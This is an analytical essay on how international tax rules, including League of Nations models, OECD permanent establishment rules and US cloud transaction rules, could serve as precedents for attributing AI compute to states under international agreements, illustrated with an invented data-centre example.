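# International tax rules for multinational digital companies as a precedent for assigning AI compute to states

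## The problem of assigning compute, or profit, to a state

International tax law has rules for deciding which country may tax the profit of a company that does business in several. Officials and economists developed the core rules in the 1920s, with plantations, factories and shipping lines in mind. For about twenty-five years, governments have been trying to adapt them to companies that sell software, advertising and computing capacity across borders, often with few people or assets in the customer's country.

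A similar question arises for compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Data centres supply it with accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads. Proposed international agreements would cap each country's compute, require countries to report it, or divide compute among them. Any of these would need a rule for compute attribution, which means deciding which state a given amount of compute counts towards. The rule is hard to write because the data centre, the owner of the chips, the company that runs them and the company that rents them are often in different countries.

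### Why an agreement needs an attribution rule

If a treaty caps each member's compute, a data centre that a company from one member runs in another could be counted twice or missed entirely. It enters both national totals if the company's home state counts everything its companies run and the host state, where the hardware stands, counts everything on its territory. It enters neither if the home state counts by territory and the host state counts by the operator's nationality. Under a reporting agreement, the national reports would then no longer add up to the world's stock of compute. Under a sharing agreement, the problem would be deciding what each state is entitled to, because a country that hosts a large cluster for foreign customers might look well supplied while its own developers have nothing to use.

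Tax officials call the first two outcomes double taxation and double non-taxation. Governments in tax disputes tend to overclaim because a treasury usually gains by claiming more profit, but under a compute cap a government gains by claiming less. Gaps are therefore probably the bigger danger for compute, unless the agreement also allocates votes, chips or something else in proportion to compute, because governments would then want to claim more.

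An agreement also has to specify how compute is measured. Compute can mean a stock (the chips that exist on a given day, or their combined speed) or a flow (the chip-hours or operations they deliver over a period). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on ways to verify AI agreements, allows a threshold to be set either as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of AI training, or as a speed in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days deliver 24 million chip-hours, and so do 100,000 chips running for ten days. A cap on flow treats the two clusters alike, while a cap on stock might forbid only the larger one. Some drafts use both measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and separately monitors training runs above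 a set number of operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have large providers notify the US government of the large data centres they own and of large cloud jobs.

Whether compute is measured as a stock of chips or a flow of chip-hours affects which states have a plausible claim to it. A stock has a location and an owner, which rarely change, while a flow has a renter and users, who can change from week to week. If a developer in one country rents a cluster for the first half of the year and a developer in another rents it for the second half, the chips stay where they are, but the year's chip-hours are split about evenly between the two countries.

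### Connecting factors and the example cluster

In law, a connecting factor is a fact that ties an activity to a state. A cluster of accelerators has at least six, which can tie it to different states. The following example uses an invented data centre and round numbers to illustrate this.

In this example, chips that cost $4 billion are in a data centre in state H. A leasing company in state L holds legal title to them and leases them for $800 million a year to its affiliate, a cloud provider in state P, where the group has its headquarters. The provider's payroll is $500 million a year, of which $400 million pays for research in P, $50 million for operations in P and $50 million for operations in H. The provider rents all the capacity to an AI developer in state D. Seventy percent of the developer's users are outside D.

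| Connecting factor | State it points to | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Where the hardware stands | H |
| Title | Where the legal owner of the chips is resident | L |
| Operator | Where the company that runs the machines or sells the service is resident | P |
| Headquarters | Where the operator's group has its top management | P |
| Renter | Where the developer that hires the capacity is resident | D |
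| User | Where the people who use the resulting models are | 30% D, 70% elsewhere |

Assigning compute by site has the most obvious practical appeal, because inspectors can visit a building and the host state can cut its power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state with territorial jurisdiction over the machines is better placed to impose its rules than one without it, because laws that reach abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. But assigning by site gives the cluster to H even if nobody in H can use any of its chips.

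Title is at the other extreme, because the owner can transfer it by contract without anyone touching a server. In the example, L has no hardware and none of the provider's staff, but it has $800 million a year of rent, a fifth of what the chips cost. Any rule that assigns compute by title would let the group choose more or less freely which state its compute is assigned to.

The operator is the party most likely to know which customer is running what, so *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes up an earlier proposal that governments use operators as record-keepers and enforcers. The paper bases this on the nationality principle of international law, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies even for conduct abroad. Two existing laws, both cited in Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, work this way for data.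 The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever it is stored, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Both laws depend on the provider's nationality, so in practice assigning compute by operator often gives the same result as assigning it by headquarters. The results differ when a group runs its foreign data centres through locally incorporated subsidiaries. "Operator" is also a little ambiguous, since half of the operations payroll in the example goes to people in H.

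If the worry behind an agreement is who might train a dangerous model, the renter matters most, and it is natural to assign the compute to D. Users are harder to include as a factor because they have some connection to the compute that answers their queries but hardly any to a training run that finished before the model went on sale.

Compute could also be assigned by the nationality of the company that sells the accelerators, which *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) considers alongside territory and the nationality of the data centre's owner. This criterion makes sense for measuring a country's dependence on suppliers, but it would be nearly useless for dividing compute outside China, since Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

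A state may also have a claim to compute that it does not control. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may assert jurisdiction over one data centre, and that whether any of them can actually restrict its use depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. An attribution rule determines which state the compute is counted towards, but it does not give that state any means of switching the compute off.

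### What the published counts show

The six factors would matter less if they usually agreed. Published counts suggest that they do not.

Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, with about 70% of the world market between them. Their unit is the cloud region, a group of linked data centres in one area that a customer selects by name. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the result by territory: 132 regions with accelerators, of which 26 are in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) gives the figures by provider, and there American companies have 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. So the American share goes from a fifth to two thirds when the connecting factor changes from site to operator, and Europe's falls from about a fifth to under a twentieth.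 Countries outside those three territories host the other 57 regions, and on the second count they have next to nothing. (The two articles disagree on the number of host countries, 33 in one and 32 in the other.)

Counting regions is a crude measure because, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* warns in describing the method, it shows which types of chip a location offers, not how many. In an earlier round of the survey, with data from October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 27 regions with AI processors in China and 22 in the United States, which would put China ahead. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for common training work, were American, and none were Chinese. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures performance instead, and estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of AI supercomputer performance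 and China around 15%. The same connecting factor therefore gives the United States either a fifth or three quarters of the world's compute, depending on the unit and on which machines the researchers include.

Richardson and colleagues studied data centres outside the United States. They gathered public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for compute. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment value is 56%. Domestic operators account for only 11% of the value. So even when a country builds a data centre at home for the sake of sovereignty, a foreign company may well run it.

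The 48% figure is uncertain. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, and excluding those projects raises the American share to about 75%. But public information about Chinese projects is limited, which probably inflates the American figure. The paper also uses an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of capacity in very large "hyperscale" data centres is inside the United States. Adding the foreign capacity that American companies operate gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of the world total within potential reach of American jurisdiction. The researchers acknowledge that this is a rough calculation on mixed data. The difference between 54% and 76% matters for attribution because both the United States and a host state could count those 22 percentage points of capacity.

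Ownership gives yet another distribution. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. China's share is therefore about 5% by ownership, 15% by site when measured by performance, 17% by site when measured by cloud regions, and 30% by operator of those same regions. The datasets differ in date and coverage, which must explain some of the spread but probably not all of it.

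Companies also use compute they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that the two companies owned very little of this hardware. The owners are mostly American too, so assigning the compute to its users instead of its owners hardly changes the national totals. It would change them if the developer were foreign, like the one in D. Compute is easy to sell across a border. The World Bank's *Compute* estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of world exports of cloud computing, compared with nearly 40% of the capacity in co-location data centres, where customers rent space for their own machines.

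### Residence, source and the claims that overlapped

Several states can each have a real connection to the same profit, just as they can to the same compute. Tax law sorts these connections into two groups. A residence state taxes a company because it is incorporated or managed there, and traditionally taxes its income from anywhere in the world. A source state taxes income because the activity or payment behind it is connected to its territory, whoever the owner is. In the example cluster, L and P are the residence states of the leasing company and the provider. H has a claim as a source state because the machines and some of the staff are there. D, where the provider's customer is, is what tax writers now call a market state, and the traditional rules give it little right to tax.

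Many states used both grounds at once, and the overlap became serious after the First World War, when tax rates were at their peak. *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion* (Carroll, 1939), a history written for the League of Nations by the lawyer who had directed its study of how to allocate income, describes how several countries would claim the same profit. The country where a company sold its goods would claim all the profit above the cost of production, the country where the company made them would claim most or all of that same profit, and the country of its head office would claim everything. Together these taxes often took more than half of a company's income, and occasionally all of it.

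Some tax offices also demanded a company's worldwide accounts, translated and adapted to local practice, to work out their share of the profit. Companies responded by setting up a separate subsidiary in each country. Tax officials then argued that parent and subsidiary formed an "economic unity", especially when the subsidiary showed a loss, and taxed the foreign parent. The argument over whether to treat a corporate group as one business or many is about as old as the taxation of multinationals.

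### The compromise of the 1920s

In 1921 the League of Nations decided to ask four economists, from Rotterdam, Turin, New York and London, whether any general principle could settle such conflicts. In *Report on double taxation submitted to the Financial Committee*, Bruins, Einaudi and colleagues (1923) proposed the principle of economic allegiance, under which a person should pay tax to each state in proportion to his economic interests there. Mehrotra, a legal scholar who has studied the archives, credits the American member, Edwin Seligman, with a vital part in revising the text. *Tax In History*, a centenary article in the journal *Intertax*, treats the report as the foundation of the present international tax regime.

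The economists broke allegiance into four elements: where wealth originates, where it is located, where the owner can enforce rights to it, and where the owner lives and disposes of it. They thought the first and last mattered most, but admitted that the scheme fitted real businesses badly. Their example was an estate in Java with a local manager, directors in Amsterdam and a shareholder in London. They could not decide whether production ended in Java or whether the "brains in Amsterdam" were an essential part of it. The same difficulty arises when the data centre is in H and the provider's managers and researchers are in P. Dividing one profit among all the stages that had produced it seemed to the economists "almost to baffle analysis".

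They also separated income, which is wealth as a flow, from capital, which is wealth as a fund, much as a compute agreement has to separate chip-hours from chips. They considered where income originated and where capital was economically located, which need not be where it physically is. For example, a ship that travels between two ports may at a given moment be in a dry dock far from both. This suggests that the physical site of a stock of chips is not necessarily the right basis for assigning it to a state, although a data centre that stays in one place for years is more like a plantation than a ship.

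For income taxes, the economists preferred that source states exempt non-residents and leave the tax to the residence state. Governments did not accept this. As Carroll recounts, a committee of tax officials from seven European countries concluded in 1925 that such an exemption could hardly work between creditor and debtor countries, since the debtor would give up much more revenue. In 1928, representatives of 27 countries met in Geneva and agreed to divide taxing rights by type of income. A source state could tax the business profits of a foreign company that had a permanent establishment there, such as a branch, factory, mine or office. The right to tax interest and dividends went mainly to the residence state, with exceptions for countries that already withheld tax on such payments. The representatives approved three alternative model conventions because national tax systems differed too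 much for one.

Early tax rules treated shipping separately. A liner earned most of its income on the high seas, and each state where it called wanted to tax a share. The United States tried several formulae for working out how much foreign lines had earned in the country, gave up in 1921, and offered to exempt them if their home countries exempted American lines. All three League models then assigned the profits of shipping and air transport to the single state where the company had its real centre of management. States accepted this rule largely because dividing the profit had proved unworkable, and they could do so without having to believe that the head office had earned all of it. The rule is perhaps the closest precedent in early tax law for assigning compute to the state where a company has its headquarters.

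Attempts at a single tax treaty among many states mostly failed. Italy and the successor states of Austria-Hungary signed a convention in Rome in 1922, but it took effect only between Italy and Austria. In the 1930s the League of Nations circulated a multilateral convention on allocating business income, but too few governments supported it to justify a conference, and the text became a template for treaties between pairs of states.

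### Nexus, allocation and the separate entity

These drafts contain two steps that treaties still follow. The first, nexus, is to decide whether a state has enough of a connection with a business to tax it at all. For business profits, the test is whether the company has a permanent establishment in the state. If it has none, the state gets no share of those profits, however much the company sells there. The second step, allocation, is to decide how much of the profit each connected state may tax. Even if H clearly has a nexus with the example cluster, it might receive little if the allocation rules credit most of the profit to research in P or to ownership in L.

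The League's committee considered two methods of allocating profit. The first divided a company's total profit among states using fractions based on sales, assets or payroll. The committee opposed this method, and its 1933 draft allowed it only as a last resort. The committee preferred to treat each establishment as an independent enterprise in similar conditions. Under this method, officials started from the establishment's own accounts and could correct any internal price to what independent parties "dealing at arm's length" would have agreed.

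Subsidiaries received similar treatment. A 1927 draft had listed affiliated companies among a group's permanent establishments. The 1928 models removed them on the ground that they were independent legal entities, and the 1933 draft let a state recapture profit only where a subsidiary had dealt with its parent on terms that were not at arm's length. In the example cluster, the leasing company and the provider belong to one group and presumably follow one plan, but under this separate-entity principle tax law treats them as two taxpayers with a contract between them. The $800 million rent moves that much income from P to L every year, and the authorities in P can object to the price more easily than to the arrangement itself.

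After the Second World War the work passed to other bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a draft model treaty in 1963 and a full one in 1977, and has revised it many times. The United Nations published its own model in 1980 for treaties between developed and developing countries. Governments negotiate bilateral treaties from both models. Both keep the permanent establishment, the arm's length test and the separate treatment of affiliates, but the UN model gives the source state more taxing rights. A construction site becomes a permanent establishment after six months under the UN model and after twelve under the OECD's, and the UN model lets the source state tax royalties that the OECD model reserves for the residence state.

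By the 2010s, two complaints about this system had become prominent. Multinationals could shift profit to low-tax countries through contracts between their own subsidiaries, and digital companies could earn large sums in countries where they had no permanent establishment. In 2013 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies began a project against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). It had 15 actions, the first of which addressed the digital economy. EY's *OECD issues final report on the tax challenges of the digital economy* (2015) records that the OECD released final reports on all 15 on October 5, 2015. The question of how to tax digital companies remained unresolved, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a two-part solution. Pillar One would give market states a portion of the profit of the largest multinationals, called Amount A, whether or not those companies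 have a permanent establishment there. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals and lets other states collect a top-up when a group has paid less than that in some country.

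## When a server gives a state the right to tax: permanent establishment

Article 5 of the OECD Model defines the permanent establishment, the treaty test of nexus for business profits. Governments have disagreed since the late 1990s about whether a computer can meet the definition. In the example cluster, the hardware is in H but all three companies are resident elsewhere, so H's claim to tax their profits depends on whether the hardware can count as a permanent establishment.

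### The conditions in Article 5

Article 5 defines a permanent establishment as a fixed place of business through which a company carries on some or all of its business. Tax authorities and courts use the OECD's official Commentary to interpret this phrase. *Update of the UN Model Double Taxation Convention* (2019), by the UN Committee of Experts on International Cooperation in Tax Matters, reprints much of the 2017 version of the Commentary.

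Almost any physical facility can be a place of business, including a machine or a pitch in a market. It is fixed if it stays on a particular site for long enough. The Model has no general minimum period, but in practice states have rarely found a permanent establishment where a business kept a place for less than six months. A ship that sails in international waters is normally not a fixed place.

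The place must also be at the company's disposal. The company need not own it, and can even be occupying it illegally. What matters is whether the company has the effective power to use the place, how much it is present there and what it does there. For example, a painter who works in a client's office building three days a week for two years has a permanent establishment in the building, but a haulier who uses a customer's delivery dock every day for years does not. Nor does a company have a supplier's factory at its disposal merely because it buys everything the factory makes. (India rejects this last example, and Germany rejects the one about the painter.)

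Finally, the company must carry on its business through the place, and its activities there must be more than preparatory or auxiliary. Collecting information for head office, for instance, would usually not be enough.

### How the conditions apply to servers

An OECD working party published its first draft on electronic commerce in 1999. Its members still disagreed the following year, so the OECD's *Revised Draft on the Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000) lists their competing positions. Some countries compared a server to an automatic oil pump, which earns money unattended. Others pointed out that a vending machine serves the people who walk past it, while an online customer can reach a server from anywhere. On this view, an online shop does business through its offices and warehouses, and the server is only a means of communication. Nellen (2000) made much the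 same argument in *Comments on the OECD's Proposed Clarification of the Commentary on Article 5* and wanted the Model to rule out servers as permanent establishments altogether.

Several countries thought a permanent establishment needed some human intervention, but they could not agree on how much, whether it had to take place in the country, or whether the people had to be employees.

The countries that wanted to include servers mostly won. Under the text that the OECD adopted in December 2000, a server that stores a website can be a place of business for the company operating it, as long as the server stays in one location, even if it could be moved. The company does not need staff there if the server can do its work without them. The website itself cannot be a place of business because it consists of software and data and has no physical location.

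A company that owns or leases a server and also operates it has the server at its disposal. A customer of a hosting service normally does not, even if it chose the server and pays according to the disk space it uses. One commentator argued that such a customer was renting part of the host's premises. The working party replied that hosting contracts are generally not contracts for renting disk space or servers. This reply leaves open the case of a customer whose contract is a lease.

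The exception for auxiliary activities depends on the company's business. An online retailer's server that only displays a catalogue falls within the exception, but one that concludes the sale, takes payment and delivers the product does not. If a company's business is running servers for others, operating them is a core activity, so the exception does not apply.

*Data centres and tax territoriality* (Stoner and Coudert, 2019) describes how Italy and France have applied these rules. In 2007 the Italian authorities found that a French video-game company had a permanent establishment in Italy, where it owned servers that sold and delivered online games. The company had no staff in Italy and ran the servers from France. France requires staff on site to operate the equipment, unless the equipment automatically performs all the functions of a sale.

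A 2016 Danish ruling is closer to the case of a rented cluster. A Danish subsidiary ran a data centre whose only customer was its foreign parent. The parent could remotely manage applications, monitor the equipment and shut down a server. But the Danish authority found that the parent did not have the data centre at its disposal, because it did not direct the subsidiary's staff and its own employees needed permission to enter. Canada had reached the same conclusion in a very similar case. These rulings gave much more weight to control of the building than to control of the computing, which seems wrong if the worry is what someone might do with the machines. They also predate the 2017 wording about "effective power to use" a place, and a tax authority might now give more weight to remote control.

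### The United Kingdom's dissent

The UK has never accepted that a server alone can be a permanent establishment. The tax authority announced this view in April 2000, and Accountancy Age's *Electronic commerce tax status of web sites and servers* (2000) mentions it alongside the government's aim of making the country the best place in the world for electronic trade by 2002. According to *INTM264700* in the current manual of HMRC, the tax authority, a server still cannot as such be a permanent establishment of a business that conducts e-commerce through a website on it, whether the business owns the server, rents it or has it at its disposal in some other way.

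A recent change in the law does not clearly end the UK's separate position on servers. According to HMRC's *INTM264200*, for periods beginning on or after January 1, 2026, British legislation on permanent establishments must follow the OECD Commentary as far as possible where the wording is substantially the same. But the Commentary records the UK's position on servers as an "observation", and the latest update keeps it. HMRC's general guidance is that observations do not express disagreement with the Commentary, but this one seems to, since the manual's page on servers states that the UK "does not concur" with other members.

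The scope of the dissent is less clear. Stoner and Coudert treat it as covering data centres in general, but the OECD text refers only to a server used by an "e-tailer". A cloud provider with its own staff and a building full of accelerators has more than a server "as such", so the provider in the example would probably be unwise to rely on the dissent if H were the UK.

### What changed in 2017 and 2025

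Action 7 of the BEPS project dealt with companies that artificially avoided having a permanent establishment, and the OECD added the resulting changes to its Model in 2017. The OECD's *Additional Guidance on the Attribution of Profits to Permanent Establishments* (2018) explains that one target was the commissionnaire arrangement, in which a local agent sells a foreign company's goods without formally making contracts in that company's name. Under the new text, an agent can create a permanent establishment by playing the principal role in contracts that the foreign company routinely concludes without material changes. If the provider in the example had a sales team in D that negotiated its contract with the developer and sent it to P for signature, D might now have a claim to tax the provider.

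The revision also narrowed the exemption for listed activities. Under the old text, a warehouse for storage and delivery could be exempt even if storage and delivery were central to the company's business, as they are for a large online retailer. The new text exempts an activity only if it is preparatory or auxiliary. Paragraph 4.1 also stops a company from splitting one operation into small pieces that would each be exempt. It applies where the company and its close affiliates carry on complementary activities in the same state as part of a cohesive business.

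The new rules on agents do not change how hosting customers are treated. A hosting provider normally makes no contracts on its customer's behalf, so it does not become the customer's agent. Whether the new rules apply also depends on each treaty, and the United States reserves the right to use the old ones.

The OECD Council adopted the next update in November 2025. It changed only a cross-reference in the paragraphs on servers (OECD, 2025). The larger changes concern employees who work from home in another country and an optional clause for oil, gas and mining. The clause lets a state tax a foreign company that works in these industries on its territory for longer than an agreed period, even if the company has no fixed place of business there. Governments can evidently agree on a special threshold for a valuable local activity when they want one, but the update contains no similar clause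 for data centres.

The update also retains several other dissents. Mexico and Portugal reserve the right not to follow the server paragraphs, Chile and Greece do not accept all of them, and Türkiye reserves its position.

### Laws that require local servers

The server rules let companies avoid a permanent establishment by keeping their servers out of the country. Data localisation laws can remove that option. In *Data Localization as Tax Nexus*, Bowler Smith and Le (2026) studied laws in Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that can compel foreign AI providers to place or control infrastructure locally. They conclude that a provider may meet the conditions of Article 5 if it sets up and controls a dedicated environment for inference (running a trained model to answer queries), even with no staff on site.

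The proposed test is based on "control and co-location", and is meant to separate this arrangement from ordinary hosting that merely complies with the law. This legal analysis supports a claim about what the rules allow, not about how often tax authorities in the five countries have used them. If the analysis is right, a state can create its own nexus by regulation. But under a compute cap that counts by site, every cluster a state forced into its territory through the same laws would use up part of its allowance.

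### The example cluster under Article 5

The leasing company in L owns $4 billion of chips in H but probably has no permanent establishment there. Under the Commentary, a company that merely leases out equipment, without an office in the state for its leasing business, does not acquire a permanent establishment through the equipment. This holds even if it supplies staff to run the machines, as long as they work under the lessee's direction and control. A pre-2017 version of the OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment* makes the same distinction for vending machines: a company that sets them up and leases them out has no permanent establishment, but one that also operates and maintains them for its own account may have one. New Zealand reserves the right to insert a stricter rule in its treaties, which would cover a company that uses or leases substantial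 equipment for more than six months. If H's treaty with L had such a rule, the leasing company would have a permanent establishment in H.

The provider almost certainly has a permanent establishment in H, because it operates the chips at a fixed site, has a $50 million payroll there, and rents out computing capacity as its core business. It could avoid this by having a local subsidiary run the data centre. The subsidiary would pay tax in H as a resident company, but it would not by itself be a permanent establishment of its parent, and the Danish ruling suggests that the parent could keep a good deal of remote control without creating one.

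The developer in D is the difficult case, because it rents all the capacity. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm that advises American companies on European data centres, warns that servers reserved for one company tend to meet the test, while shared cloud servers carry a lower risk. But the Commentary's factory example suggests that taking a supplier's whole output is not enough. If the developer only logs in from D and the provider's staff run the machines, it probably has no permanent establishment in H. If it leases a separate hall, operates the machines itself and controls access to them, it probably does, even if the chips do the same work.

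### Why a server establishment earns so little

Even where H passes the nexus test, it may tax only the profit that belongs to the establishment. Commentators warned the OECD in 2000 that attributing profit to a server would be extremely hard. The working party agreed that this was an important concern, but considered that whether a permanent establishment exists should be decided first, however hard its profit is to calculate.

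The usual method for attributing profit is still the League's independent-enterprise test, now applied to the establishment's functions, assets and risks. The OECD's approach gives great weight to where people make the important decisions. No one at an unstaffed server decides which customers to accept, what to charge or how much risk to bear, so the profit from those decisions goes to the offices where people make them. The server's share is roughly what a contractor would charge to keep it running. Bowler Smith and Le would divide an AI provider's profit similarly, assigning routine returns to local hosting and the residual to model development and data curation abroad.

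Suppose the authorities in H and P agree that the provider's establishment in H should earn its operating payroll plus 10%. If we ignore power and other local costs, H could tax a profit of $5 million, and a 20% tax would raise $1 million. H could not tax the $800 million rent for the chips, because the provider would deduct it and the leasing company would receive it in L. If the provider then found a way to run the site from P, H could no longer tax most of the $5 million either.

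The argument for a small return is weaker for accelerators than it was for the web servers of 2000, because the chips account for so much of the service's cost. If the provider owned them directly, H could argue that the provider's establishment there should earn something on $4 billion of equipment. A 5% return would be $200 million before financing costs, or 40 times the profit in the first calculation. The share that H receives therefore depends heavily on the ownership structure, which the group can choose. Bloomberg Law's *Impact of Cloud Computing on Permanent Establishments* (2015) argues more broadly that cloud computing is making permanent establishment obsolete, both as a threshold for taxation and as a way to measure profit.

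### Nexus without a physical place

Some governments have responded by dropping the requirement that a company have a physical presence in the state. The idea is about as old as the server rules. eWeek reported that one or two countries had told the OECD that a state should be able to tax a company with no physical presence there, and that India had reportedly tried to tax Sabre, an American travel-reservation company.

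India later added a "significant economic presence" test to its domestic law, with thresholds that took effect in April 2021. A foreign company meets the test if its yearly revenue from transactions with people in India exceeds 20 million rupees (roughly a quarter of a million dollars), or if it systematically solicits business from, or interacts with, at least 300,000 users there. Nigeria adopted a similar rule in 2020. Its tests include yearly turnover of 25 million naira from listed digital activities, use of a Nigerian web domain, and sustained interaction with people in Nigeria, for example by setting prices in naira.

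A treaty that contains the permanent establishment test generally overrides these rules, so they mainly affect companies from countries without such a treaty. OECD members had agreed in the earlier Commentary that a customer's residence in a state, or use of a service there, was not a sufficient reason to tax a foreign supplier that did its work elsewhere. Amount A would depart from that principle for the largest multinationals.

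Under an Indian-style rule, and if no treaty prevented it, D could claim nexus over the provider because the developer pays the provider far more than the threshold. Every country with at least 300,000 of the developer's users could claim nexus over the developer. This might work for profit, because a second step divides the money. It would be a poor way to count chips, because dozens of states could have nexus with the same cluster and the rule doesn't determine how many chips each should report.

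### Site as a rule for counting compute

A compute agreement could borrow only the physical part of Article 5. It would count a cluster in the state where it stands, whoever owns it and whether or not anyone works there. The rule that a server is fixed if it is not actually moved would also be useful, because operators can ship accelerators to another country fairly easily but rarely do so in the middle of a job. H would report all of the chips because they are all in H, so the agreement would not need a calculation like the one that leaves H with $5 million of profit.

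A few machines, such as those in a data centre on a ship in international waters, would have no host state. The same would be true of a cluster in orbit, since no OECD member accepts that a satellite in geostationary orbit is in any state's territory.

Remote use is a more serious problem. The developer can train a model on the whole cluster without sending anyone to H, and counting compute by site would add nothing to D's total. D could stay under its cap by renting abroad for as long as other states had room under theirs, which would undermine an agreement meant to limit what each country's developers can do. The training would also use up H's allowance, even though H might have no say over the model.

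Asking who has the cluster at their disposal could correct for this, but it would bring in the weakness of the hosting rules. Stoner and Coudert describe a hosting agreement as a way for a company to avoid a permanent establishment, and the UN Committee of Experts on International Cooperation in Tax Matters recognises that businesses could set their contract terms to do this. The Committee relies on laws and court doctrines against tax avoidance to address the problem, but few states are likely to have equivalents for compute. Contract terms cannot change a count based only on where clusters are, which is a strong reason to keep location separate from control.

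Operators could also split a cluster. Tax law has no minimum number of servers, but a compute agreement probably would, such as the 16 H100s in one of the drafts described earlier. Five affiliates could each install 15 H100s at different sites in one country, and each would stay below that threshold. An aggregation rule modelled on paragraph 4.1 would treat them as one operation with 75 chips. But paragraph 4.1 covers only activities within a single state and only closely related companies, which broadly means common control or an interest of more than 50%. A rule with the same limits would not apply if the 75 chips were spread across five countries, or if the developer rented them from five unrelated providers. To cover those cases, the rule would have to track which chips run the same workload, as well as where they are.

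Dissents like the UK's would also do more damage in a compute agreement. When the UK does not tax a foreign company's server, the company's residence state can normally still tax the profit. But if a host state decided that unstaffed clusters did not count, no other state would report them unless the agreement assigned them to the operator's or owner's state as a fallback.

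## Cloud computing as a service or a lease, and where it is performed

A developer that pays for a year of computing capacity could be renting machines or buying a service that the provider performs with them. The developer's engineers might not notice the difference, but tax law treats rent and service fees differently, so governments have had to decide which one a cloud payment is. If it is a service fee, they also need to know where the provider performs the service, which is hard to say when the work is mostly automated and the staff and machines are in different countries.

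### Why the label matters

US tax law gives every item of income a source, either inside or outside the United States. As the tax section of the New York State Bar Association explains in a report on the cloud rules, the United States taxes foreign companies mainly on their US-source income. It taxes American companies on their worldwide income, but lets them credit foreign taxes only up to the US tax due on their foreign-source income. Rent has its source where the customer uses the property, while a service fee has its source where the provider performs the service. The rule for services has barely changed since Congress enacted it in 1921.

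Suppose P in the example cluster is the United States. If the developer's payment is rent, all of it has a foreign source, because the chips are in H. If the payment is a service fee, part of it has a US source, because the provider's researchers and some of its operations staff work in P.

The label can also decide whether any tax is due. The Tax Adviser's *New IRS rules for digital content and cloud transactions* describes a foreign company that sells Americans access to its software through a US reseller. If the reseller's payments to the foreign company are licence fees, the United States taxes the gross amount at 30% unless a treaty lowers the rate. It does not tax the payments if they are fees for a service performed abroad.

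### From nine factors to one label

In 2019 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, proposed classifying each cloud contract as either a lease or a service, depending on all the relevant facts. The proposal, *Classification of Cloud Transactions and Transactions Involving Digital Content*, listed nine factors, six from a 1984 statute and three from court decisions.

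Under these factors, a contract looks more like a service if the customer does not possess the equipment and has no control over it beyond using it over a network, and if the provider can choose which machine to use and replace it with a comparable one. It also looks more like a service if the provider maintains the machines as part of a larger operation, uses them to serve other customers at the same time, and bears the financial risk of failing to perform. The same is true if the customer has no significant economic stake in the equipment, pays according to use and not merely for time, and pays substantially more than the equipment alone would rent for.

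One of the older cases the IRS cited involved a time charter, the hire of a ship together with its crew. The taxpayer divided the price into a lease part and a service part, but the court put the whole charter in one category. A compute cluster that comes with its own operations staff also combines equipment with labor.

The Treasury expected most cloud contracts to be services and asked the public for realistic examples of leases, but received none. The final rule, Treasury Decision 10022, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 14, therefore dropped the factors and classified every cloud transaction as a service. The Treasury reasoned that a cloud provider typically keeps possession and economic control of the servers and can decide which ones to use. It also thought a fixed rule would be easier for companies to follow and for the IRS to enforce than a list of factors.

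The rule is narrower than it sounds because it covers only cloud transactions, defined as those through which a person obtains "on-demand network access" to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources. Supplying a server without such access falls outside the definition, and the old factors still apply to it. It is therefore not very surprising that nobody could find a cloud transaction that was a lease, since the transactions most likely to be leases were outside the definition.

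The rule covers only the international parts of the US tax code. Bloomberg Law's *Digital Content, Cloud Rules See Mostly Clear Skies Ahead* (2025) mentions a separate notice in which the Treasury asked whether to extend the rule to the whole code.

### Virtual machines, reserved servers and model access

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer. A provider can run many of them on one physical server, and the customer usually doesn't know which server theirs is on. Paying to use a virtual machine is close to the first example in the Federal Register, in which a company pays a monthly fee for computing power on a provider's servers and runs its own software there. The transaction in that example is a service under the final rule, and it would also have been one under the nine factors.

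A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine that the customer uses without the provider's virtualisation software. Providers often reserve such machines for one customer for months or years. Exclusive use and a fixed monthly price both favour treating the arrangement as a lease. The 2019 proposal nevertheless classified dedicated servers as a service in one example, because the provider kept the machines in its own building, maintained them, could replace them and bore the risk of damage. The provider's fee was also well above the servers' rental value. That might not be true of a large AI cluster, where the chips account for most of the cost.

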